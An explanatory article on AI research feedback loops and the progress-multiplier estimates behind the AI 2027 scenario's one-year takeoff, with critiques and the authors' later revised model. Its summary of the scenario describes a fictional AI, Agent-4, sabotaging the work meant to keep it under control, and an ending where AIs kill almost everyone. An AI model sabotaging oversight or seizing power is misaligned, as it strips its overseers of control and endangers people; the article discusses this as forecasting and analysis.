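# AI research feedback loops and the pace of AI scenarios such as AI 2027

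## What a progress multiplier is and how scenarios use it

An AI research feedback loop is a process in which AI systems help people develop better AI systems, which then help more. Such a loop already exists, since AI models write code for the people who build them, but researchers disagree about how strong it is. With a weak loop, AI would keep improving at about its recent pace, while with a strong one it could go from coding well to beating humans at nearly every mental task in months. The usual measure of the loop's strength is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Later papers call it "AI R&D uplift", where R&D means research and development.

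### Origins of the idea

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same. The argument doesn't include a rate of improvement, so it is consistent with each generation bringing a smaller gain than the last until progress gradually stops.

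Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He framed it as a question about returns on reinvestment, or how much more ability a system gains by using its current ability to improve itself.

Ten years later Tom Davidson modelled the question economically in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His unit is effective compute, which is physical computing power ("compute") multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. His main model is not meant for the period after AI has automated all of AI research, which a separate part of his report covers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, summarise the result of that part as a 65% chance that progress would accelerate through software alone. If that happened, the median gain in effective compute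 would be a factor of 100 to 1,000.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read scenario about such a loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote it with three others. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, published it on 3 April 2025. The scenario describes the coming years as a story, at first in stretches of several months and then, through 2027, month by month.

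AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Each of its models, from Agent-1 onwards, takes over more of the work of building the next. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which puts a Chinese rival close behind, and soon afterwards OpenBrain's AI does all of the company's coding. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to press on or slow down. The story then has two alternative endings, one in which the company races ahead and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone, and one in which the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in charge.

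The AI Futures Project wrote the racing ending of *AI 2027* first, as the course that seemed most plausible to the team, and added the hopeful branch afterwards. *AI 2027* is presented as a forecast, with caveats. The online edition explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for these events at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. They also thought it plausible that the events of 2027 would run up to about five times slower or faster. The project's *About Us* page describes April 2027, when OpenBrain has just automated coding, as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

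The numbers behind the story are in separate supplements. *Takeoff Forecast* covers takeoff, the period between the automation of AI research work and superintelligence. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast came late, and that making the story's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant a great deal of rewriting. He recalled that the forecast helped to space the milestones but otherwise mainly explained reasoning that the authors already had. So the one-year takeoff in the story and the one-year median in the forecast are not two separate pieces of evidence.

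### Hardware progress and software progress

Developers can make AI more capable by using more computing power (hardware progress) or by getting more out of the computing power they have (software progress). OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27, two hundred times as many. Software progress comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, which let a developer match GPT-4's ability with fewer operations or reach a new ability with the same number. AI 2027 attributes roughly half of recent AI progress to hardware and half to software.

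They put the loop in software because a developer can use an improved algorithm almost immediately to train a better model, which can then start looking for the next improvement. A better chip design is no use until factories have produced the chip in quantity, which takes far longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore forecast a takeoff in which training compute does not grow. This assumption is cautious in one respect, since more chips would speed up progress further. But testing new algorithms also takes a lot of compute, so a fixed stock of chips limits how many ideas researchers can test.

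### The definition

The progress multiplier compares two versions of the same leading company, neither of which may significantly expand its computing power. One uses the latest AI to improve its algorithms, and the other may use only AI from 2024 or earlier for that purpose. If the second version needs N weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N. At a multiplier of 5, a year of the second version's software progress takes the first 52 ÷ 5 = 10.4 weeks. At 1.5, the value AI 2027 uses for early 2026, it takes about 35 weeks.

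The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster does not by itself produce a multiplier of 100. The comparison case without AI may still use AI models in fixed roles, such as subjects of experiments or generators of training data. Its human workforce is the one OpenBrain would have had if past hiring trends had continued. If the comparison used a company's actual staff, the company could raise its multiplier by firing researchers.

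The multiplier is also a relative speed, so it can be high even when very little progress remains before a company reaches the limits of its methods. The online scenario illustrates this with the cost of training a GPT-4-class model. Suppose that human research alone would halve the cost every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers alone would run out of improvements after another five to ten years, the company with AI would run out after 18 to 37 days.

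Nobody can observe a multiplier directly, because no AI company has an otherwise identical counterpart that doesn't use AI. Every value in AI 2027 therefore depends on an estimate of what such a company would have achieved.

A multiplier of 5 on software also means much less than 5 on AI progress as a whole, because AI research does nothing in the short run to speed up the supply of chips. If software and hardware each supply half of normal progress, and only the software half accelerates, the overall speed-up is

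(0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) = 3.

A footnote in AI 2027 uses a simpler rule, halving the multiplier, so that a fourfold speed-up of algorithmic progress roughly doubles overall progress. The calculation above gives 2.5. The two methods nearly agree at high multipliers, but halving fails at low ones. It would turn a multiplier of 1.5 into 0.75, a slowdown, whereas the calculation above gives 1.25.

### Four milestones and their multipliers

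*Takeoff Forecast* divides the takeoff into steps between four milestones, each with an exact definition:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times faster. It must also be cheap: with 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers. Humans still choose the experiments.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. The job now includes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them.
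- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and its median researcher. The authors measure gaps as ratios, so if the best researcher were worth three median ones, this AI would be worth nine of the best.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The yardstick is again twice the gap between the best and the median, here among all the professionals in each field.

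*Takeoff Forecast* gives these milestones multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, based partly on small surveys of AI researchers and largely on the authors' judgment. In the story, the multiplier rises through the following values. Those for November and December come from *Takeoff Forecast*, which pairs each milestone with a date in the racing ending.

| Date in the story | System or milestone | Multiplier |
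|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

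AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 4 in its story and 5 in its forecast. The difference is small given that its range for that number runs from 3.4 to 10, before allowing for errors in the method. It also depicts the multiplier rising to 1,000,000 by 2035, but that figure is tentative, and AI 2027 says the story would go basically the same way if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

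Even in AI 2027, progress speeds up far less than the amount of AI labour would suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, but software progress speeds up only fourfold. In September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast, so each copy does about a year's thinking every week. The progress multiplier is still only about 50, because the company has too few chips to test everything its AIs propose.

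### From multipliers to dates

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate the human-only time, the time human researchers alone would need to cross the gap on fixed hardware. They then run a simulation in which AI help shortens that time, with the multiplier rising gradually from its value at the start of the gap to its value at the end.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes no time, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, its median estimate is that the step would take four years with humans alone doing the research. A constant progress multiplier of 5 would cut those four years to about ten months, and a constant 25 would cut them to about two months. The simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, or just under four months.

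The median estimates for the two later gaps are 19 and 95 years of human-only research, with very wide ranges. Together, the three gaps add up to more than a century of human research. In the forecast they take roughly one year only because the multipliers are so large by then. If every multiplier were half as high, each gap would take about twice as long.

### Amdahl's law

The commonest objection to large multipliers comes from computer engineering. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the job runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs

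1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time. A tool that makes coding ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.8. A tool that makes coding instant speeds it up by a factor of 2, and no coding tool can do better, because the other half of the job still takes as long as before. If the tools cover 90% of the job, the ceiling is 10.

AI 2027 guesses that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, and concludes that research as a whole would go five times faster. Under the formula alone, coding would have to make up about 81% of the work for that to follow, which AI 2027 doesn't claim. Its estimate assumes that abundant, nearly free coding would change which research the company does. For instance, teams could catch bugs before an experiment wastes any compute, or redesign a project so that it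 needs smaller experiments.

Critics argue that if some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, AI research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply with an imaginary AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but useless at carrying them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. If the AI picks much better experiments, the company can still more than double its progress, because it learns more from each one.

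The reply is correct in principle, because Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work. A laboratory that learns twice as much from every experiment needs only half as many, which also shrinks the stages that AI cannot speed up. But the reply works only if AI can choose experiments far better than the best humans do, and the authors accept that without such gains, hardware shortages and waiting times would bring sharply diminishing returns. The case for multipliers of 250 and 2,000 therefore depends mostly on how far AI's research taste can exceed the human range, and the authors' main evidence on this skill is a survey of eight researchers.

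## AI 2027's case for a steep loop

AI 2027 derives its one-year takeoff from a short calculation with seven main inputs: three human-only times and four multipliers. These inputs largely determine the date for superintelligence, so the case for a steep loop depends on where each number came from. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain all seven and usually say when a number is a guess.

### How seven numbers produce one year

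Take a gap that human researchers alone would need H years to cross. The company's multiplier is *a* at the start of the gap and *b* at the end. The simulation makes the multiplier grow exponentially as the work gets done, so each equal portion of the work raises it by the same factor. Halfway from the superhuman coder (multiplier 5) to the superhuman AI researcher (25), for instance, it stands at about 11. Adding up the time that every small portion of the work takes gives the calendar time T:

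T = H × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the gap after the superhuman coder this is 4 × (0.20 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.40 years.

| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier, start to end | Time by the formula | Simulated median | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
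| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years | 64 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years | 590 |

The formula and the simulation give different gaps after the superhuman coder mainly because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the gap is zero. Setting 15% of the runs to zero lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, which the formula converts to 0.34.

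The formula's three times add up to 0.86 years (about 10 months), while the forecast's median for the whole takeoff is about 13 months. The difference arises because some runs in each gap take extremely long, which makes the median of the sum larger than the sum of the medians. The long runs also make the forecast much more uncertain than the story. Its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which implies at least a 10% chance that better software alone would not produce superintelligence this century.

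Much of the speed comes from feedback within each gap. If the multiplier stayed at its starting value until the company reached the next milestone, the three gaps would take 1.9 years, more than twice as long.

### Where the human-only years come from

AI 2027 estimates the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher by listing what the best coding AI might still lack and guessing how long humans would need to supply it.

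- Nothing (15%). People have a poor record of guessing which skills AI will find hard, so research taste might arrive together with coding.
- The right practice (25%). AI companies train models on large sets of tasks, and the tasks that produced the coder may not have exercised research skill. Engineers would have to build new ones, such as predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The authors guess 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4.
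- The right practice, at a much higher cost in compute (30%). With a fixed stock of chips, the company would first have to make its training methods more efficient. The guess is about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15.
- A new scientific idea (30%). Code is easy to grade, because it passes its tests or fails them, but whether a piece of research was worth doing is much harder to grade. If that difference goes deep, the methods that produced the coder won't produce a researcher. The guess is again about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15.

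Blending the three non-zero cases gives a median of 4 years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years, although the same document later gives the upper end as 20. The only evidence for this estimate is that AI has overcome comparable barriers within years rather than decades.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland called the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. Researchers can compare their best colleagues with average ones from experience, but none has worked on improving a superhuman coder without its help. He recalled that Kokotajlo had some ideas for the early numbers, which Lifland extrapolated to the later milestones.

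That extrapolation produced the 19 years. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so AI 2027 assumes that ability depends on how many times a company has doubled its cumulative research effort. It guesses that an AI as good as the company's median researcher would arrive after about 10 years of research, counted in years of work at the 2025 pace, and that reaching the level of the best researcher would take another 5 years. Those 5 years are the 4 years above plus an allowance for the median-level AI arriving somewhat before the superhuman coder. Going from 10 years to 15 multiplies cumulative effort by 1.5.

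The next gap is twice as large as the one between the median and the best researcher, so crossing it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice more. That raises it from 15 years to 33.75, an increase of 18.75 years.

The result depends heavily on the 5-year guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland also calculate that a guess of 10 years would give 60 years instead of 19. Their range for the guess is 1 to 25 years. Putting those two values into the rule gives about 2 and 390 years, so this range alone accounts for nearly all of their published range of 2.3 to 380. They give no range for the 10 years of earlier effort.

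AI 2027 measures the distance to superintelligence in units of the gap just described. It estimates that superintelligence in AI research alone is a little less than one unit away. It adds about half a unit for extending the ability to every other cognitive task, because it expects most of the skill to carry over. It then raises the total from 1.25 units to 1.5 to allow for a change in the returns to research. With every input at its median, the rule gives about 80 years, and the simulation gives 95, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. AI 2027 says the upper figure is probably too high, but considers it conceivable that software progress on fixed hardware would slow dramatically before reaching superintelligence.

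### What an r of about 4 means

The same guesses determine r, the returns to research effort, which is how many times AI research capacity doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Going from 10 years to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling in effort. Over that stretch, the AI goes from the level of the median researcher to that of the best. AI 2027 counts this as roughly a fivefold gain in research speed, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4.

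With an r above 1, each doubling of capacity takes less time than the one before. Tom Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give 1.2 as his more recent figure. If a company added 50% to all the research it had ever done, its AI research capacity would multiply by about 5 with an r of 4, 2.25 with an r of 2, and 1.6 with an r of 1.2. All three values imply acceleration at first, but r falls as software approaches its limits, and a small drop from 1.2 would be enough to stop the acceleration.

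The r of 4 was not measured. If the 5-year guess were 10 years, the same method would give an r of about 2.3, close to Davidson's older figure, and 2 is well within the forecast's stated uncertainty. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) described this r as "crudely estimated". By its estimate, each doubling of the multiplier in the old forecast took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

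Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for a value above Davidson's. Davidson mainly measures software progress by how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015. This leaves out abilities that the older algorithms could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not match the best programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they think that isn't enough.

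The AI 2027 team is probably right that efficiency measures miss something, but they also admit that the missing part is harder to measure. Their argument therefore supports some value above Davidson's, but not 4 in particular. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, so they and the AI 2027 team mostly disagree about how steep the loop would be.

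### The multiplier of 5

To estimate how nearly instant coding would affect research as a whole, AI 2027 lists the ways a company could use it to learn more from the same chips and gives a guessed range for each.

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Guessed speed-up |
|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting fewer runs | 1.2 to 2 |
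| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest effect is on how companies divide their chips. Suppose a team has 20% of the company's compute. Today, giving it all of the compute would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while the team wrote code. With instant coding, the team could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished and would work about five times as fast. A company could then concentrate its chips on whichever project mattered most.

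The five guesses multiply to 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. This range treats the errors in the guesses as independent, so that some cancel out. If the authors were too optimistic about all five, the product could be as low as 1.9, and if they were too pessimistic about all five, it could be as high as 18. They settled on 5 after considering two corrections. A superhuman coder would also have some research taste, which argues for a higher number, but the same method gives an implausible result for the superhuman AI researcher, which argues for a lower one.

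### Three routes to 25

The implausible result was a multiplier of 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. AI 2027 started from the coder's multiplier of 5 and added the further gains that a superhuman AI researcher would bring, such as catching flawed designs, stopping hopeless experiments early and choosing better ones. AI 2027 discarded the figure because it "feels too high".

Interviews with five AI researchers, which supplied another of the estimates, offered a better reason for the correction. The researchers' guesses for separate effects multiplied to an average of about 14, but their direct estimates of the total speed-up averaged about 5. One likely explanation is that the effects overlap. For example, a team that catches a bug before a run has less to gain from stopping that run early. The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder comes from the same kind of list of separate effects,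 but it was corrected only from 5.8. This multiplier matters a lot because it sets the pace at the start of the takeoff.

AI 2027 bases a second estimate on polls. It considers a company in which a digital copy replaces each employee and works 30 times faster. The chips don't speed up, so each copy has only a thirtieth of the compute per hour of its own working time. AI 2027 uses two informal polls to estimate how much this would slow the copies' work. A Twitter poll asked how much faster people's research would go with ten times as much compute, and the median of the 185 answers was between 1.2 and 2 times faster. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers put the gain from ten times the compute at 1.18 times, and said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their present speed.

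The estimate uses 40% instead of the poll's 60% because Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that researchers at leading companies rely more on compute than the people polled, and would lose more without it. Extrapolating from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they arrived at 22% of a 30-fold speed-up, or about 7. The formula in their footnote gives 26%, which would make the speed-up nearly 8, but this error is small compared with the effect of choosing 40%, since 60% would have given a starting figure of about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed over whether to allow for AIs working around the clock, which Lifland thought should raise the 7 to about 10.

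They then multiplied the 7 by three more factors. They estimated by brainstorming that having 30 times as many workers contributed a factor of 3. Having only copies of the best researchers contributed a factor of 2.5, and the resulting loss of diversity reduced the total by between 5% and about 70%. The product was 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

AI 2027 bases the 2.5 on a survey its authors carried out between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25, compared with the authors' own guess of 4. A real company already has some top people, so they counted half of that jump on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

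The remaining estimate starts from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports the interviews with the five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the research organisation asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, with the same skills and 30 times the speed, had taken over the company's work while compute kept growing at its recent rate. It then asked how long the company would take to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years, though some researchers chose other periods.

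| Researcher | Answer | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised these answers as a speed-up of about 5. They doubled it to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the imagined copies had ordinary employees' skills rather than the best researcher's. The result was 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

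Most of the five interviewees expected the time experiments take to run to be the main limit, and they stressed how unsure they were. Forethought describes them as a small and biased sample, recruited through its own contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their answers are averages over years of progress, so they include any acceleration or slowdown each person expected along the way, whereas a progress multiplier compares speeds at one moment. Researcher 4, for example, expected a tenfold speed-up over the first three years' worth of progress but only about a threefold one over ten years' worth.

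AI 2027 calls it surprising that its last two estimates, 26 and 24, came out so close, and it chooses 25 partly for that reason. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same 2.5 from eight people, so an error in that figure would move both together. And if the Slack poll's 60% had not been adjusted, the estimate from polls would have been about 50.

### Beyond the best human

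A survey can't cover colleagues who are better than any human, so AI 2027 extrapolates from its survey of eight people. In that survey, research taste alone accounted for a 3.25-fold difference, out of 6.25-fold overall. AI 2027 uses the smaller number because choosing experiments is probably what limits progress once AI does all the engineering. It places the superintelligent AI researcher two 3.25-fold jumps above the best human, which is roughly a factor of 10 and raises 25 to 250.

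Superintelligence is another 1.25 of these double jumps away, by the same count that gave the 95 years. A straight extrapolation would multiply 250 by about 18, giving roughly 4,400. AI 2027 multiplies by 8 instead, to allow for falling returns, and gets 2,000. It also uses 1.5 units of distance for the human-only time but only 1.25 for the multiplier, which is cautious because both choices lengthen the takeoff.

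The step beyond the human range depends on the beliefs that people differ widely in research taste and that taste can go far higher than any human's. To support the first belief, AI 2027 cites its own survey, conversations with researchers, and the very high pay that AI companies offer their top people. It adds that the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Ability seems to keep rising towards the top of this range, with no sign of a ceiling.

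AI 2027 then argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the best human alive happened to have the best possible research taste. A population a thousand or a million times larger than ours would probably contain someone with about 10 times better taste, which is roughly the level of the scenario's superintelligent AI researcher. Since human minds are only a small part of all possible minds, AI could go further still. AI 2027's guess is that the best possible taste would make research at least 1,000 times more productive than the best human's does. It calls the argument highly speculative, and compares making it to being a caveman who has walked into the sea until he can no longer stand, and wonders how deep it is miles out.

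There seems to be some room for AI to exceed the best human. The closest evidence on how much this would speed up research comes from Forethought, which asked five people who run these experiments for a living what would happen if AI copies spent far more time planning them. Two expected the experiments to go only 10% to 15% faster, and another two expected a speed-up of between 2 and 5 times. One doubter argued that noise in experimental data limits how well anyone can choose experiments, and that many people are already good at it. Another interviewee thought that a few experiments are far more useful than the rest, so finding them more often would help a great deal. The question was about AIs that think longer, not AIs with better judgement than any human, so the pessimistic answers don't refute a multiplier of 250.

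### Uncertainty that the simulation leaves out

Each run of the simulation draws new human-only times but uses the same four multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the forecast's limitations and attribute it to lack of time. So the published ranges, though wide, don't include the chance that the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier is 8 or 100, both of which fall inside their own ranges for it. The later multipliers build on that one, since 250 is ten times 25 and 2,000 is eight times 250, so an error in the 25 would change the length of every gap.

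AI 2027 acknowledges that its figure for the superhuman coder's multiplier is "just a guess" and could be much higher or lower. A disclaimer added in December 2025 says that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and that this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. A footnote adds that some of the inputs were Kokotajlo's and some Lifland's, and that the overall result is closer to Kokotajlo's view, although both find it plausible.

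### FutureSearch's estimates

The closest thing to a second opinion came from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also worked on AI 2027's forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. Four of its forecasters estimated the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. Three estimated the next gap, assuming a superhuman AI researcher exists in 2027.

| Quantity | AI 2027 authors | FutureSearch |
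|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, calendar time | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, human-only time | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, calendar time | 0.3 years (0.04 to about 6) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1) |

The 6 in the last row is a correction of the 56 years in the published table. The table's inputs give about 6, which also fits the published range of dates for that milestone.

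FutureSearch thought human researchers alone would get from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher faster than AI 2027 estimated, but it expected the actual step to take about three times as long. Dividing its human-only median by its calendar median gives an average speed-up of roughly 12, compared with 64 for AI 2027. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the forecasts differed mainly on how much AI labour speeds up research, and much less on how far research has to go. FutureSearch was also less concerned about very long delays, with an upper limit of about 2 years.

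Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, explain why FutureSearch expected slower progress. Experiments can take weeks, months or even years to give results, and programmers and researchers rely on extensive knowledge of their organisation and the world, which an AI would also have to acquire. Schwarz et al. think AI 2027 takes these obstacles into account but may underestimate them. They also doubt that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for internal use when it could be earning money from customers. FutureSearch's forecasters also expected the starting point to come later, with a median date of 2033 for superhuman coding (Schwarz, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*).

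## The authors' revised model and METR's simpler one

In December 2025 the AI 2027 team moved part of the way towards its critics' position. The AI Futures Project replaced its separate forecasts for the superhuman coder and for the takeoff with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. In some runs the feedback loop still produces superintelligence within months. But AI speeds up progress before full coding automation much less than in the old forecast, and in most runs better research taste alone doesn't keep progress accelerating afterwards. Two months later Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a much simpler model. It leaves out research taste and still projects that AI will do nearly all AI research by the early 2030s.

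### Coding, research taste and full automation

The first stage of the AI Futures Model ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff while using 5% of its compute. An AI qualifies if a present-day company with it and no human coders would work as fast as one with human coders and no AI. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also had to meet targets for speed and number of copies.

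The team forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long skilled humans take) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the team extends the trend to a length that it guesses would amount to full coding automation. It then adjusts for a probable slowdown in the growth of chips, investment and staff, which delays the date, and for AI help with research, which brings it forward. The team also expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach.

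The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when experiment compute is scarce, how good the Automated Coder's research taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. The superhuman AI researcher is an easier milestone than it was in AI 2027 because it no longer has to work 30 times faster. It has to automate coding and match the taste of the company's best researcher using 1% of the compute.

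The third stage begins when AI does all the research. Extra coding help then matters less and less, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. In some runs of the model, superintelligence arrives a few months after the superhuman AI researcher, while in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence arrives only once more compute is available.

### The taste-only singularity

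Which of these happens depends largely on whether better research taste can sustain the loop by itself. In that case, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", each doubling of the progress multiplier after full automation would take less time than the one before, even with no added compute and no further gains in coding.

Whether each doubling of software efficiency takes more or less time than the last depends on how much harder it gets to find improvements and how much the AI's taste improves over the same period. At the team's median values, each doubling raises the research needed for further progress by a factor of 2^0.315, or 1.24, and taste by a factor of 2^0.248, or 1.19. Because taste doesn't quite keep up, the next doubling takes about 5% longer.

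It takes about four doublings of efficiency to double taste once, and the delays compound. Each doubling of the multiplier therefore takes about 1.2 times as long as the last. The team calls this ratio *b*:

b = 2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1) = 1.2

If *b* is below 1, the doublings get faster, and if it is above 1, they get slower. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, an increase of about 1,000 times, would then take 13 months with a *b* of 0.7 and nearly nine years with a *b* of 1.2.

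In the AI 2027 forecast, *b* was about 0.7. With fixed compute, *b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1). The project gives two values of *r* for that forecast, 2.77 and 1.56, which correspond to *b* values of 0.64 and 0.78. These *r* values seem to belong to the two later gaps between milestones. The *r* of about 4 for the first gap would give a *b* of 0.59.

The simulated values of *b* vary widely around the median of 1.2. In 38% of the simulations *b* is below 1, so progress accelerates through taste alone, and in 17% it is below 0.7, which is at least as steep as in AI 2027. Starting from the median, if everything else stayed the same, taste would need to improve only about a quarter faster to bring *b* down to 1, but more than two and a half times as fast to bring it down to 0.7.

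Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from estimating how fast AI research taste improves, which the old forecast never did directly. For the new model, the team looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures and assumed that research taste would behave similarly. That is a better basis than a guess about human-only time, but skill at choosing experiments may not improve as fast as skills that are easier to test. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and that finding the right way to model takeoff matters more at this stage than evidence about particular values.

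A *b* above 1 doesn't rule out a quick takeoff, because the AI Futures Model, unlike the old forecast, lets the company's compute keep growing. It gives a 38% chance of going from superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as AI 2027's median. It also gives a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity, but that is a separate estimate. Runs that reach a superhuman coder early tend to accelerate more steeply. Among those that reach one in 2027, 35% have a *b* lower than AI 2027's.

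Both lead authors think takeoff would be somewhat faster than in the model's output. Lifland raised the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason is that the simulation leaves out AI's effect on designing and building chips and on the wider economy. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move to research that needs fewer chips.

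### Why the superhuman coder moved five years

With every input at its median, one version of the team's April 2025 timelines forecast put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gives December 2031. The team breaks down the difference as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI help before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
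| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | about 1 year |

The two years come from three faults in the old forecast. First, it left out how research gets harder as software improves. It therefore assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research forever, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. When research gets harder, a lasting doubling of effort instead produces a lead that eventually stops growing. With the new model's median value for this effect, and ignoring feedback, software would end up about nine times as efficient as it would have been without the extra effort, and would then improve at the old rate.

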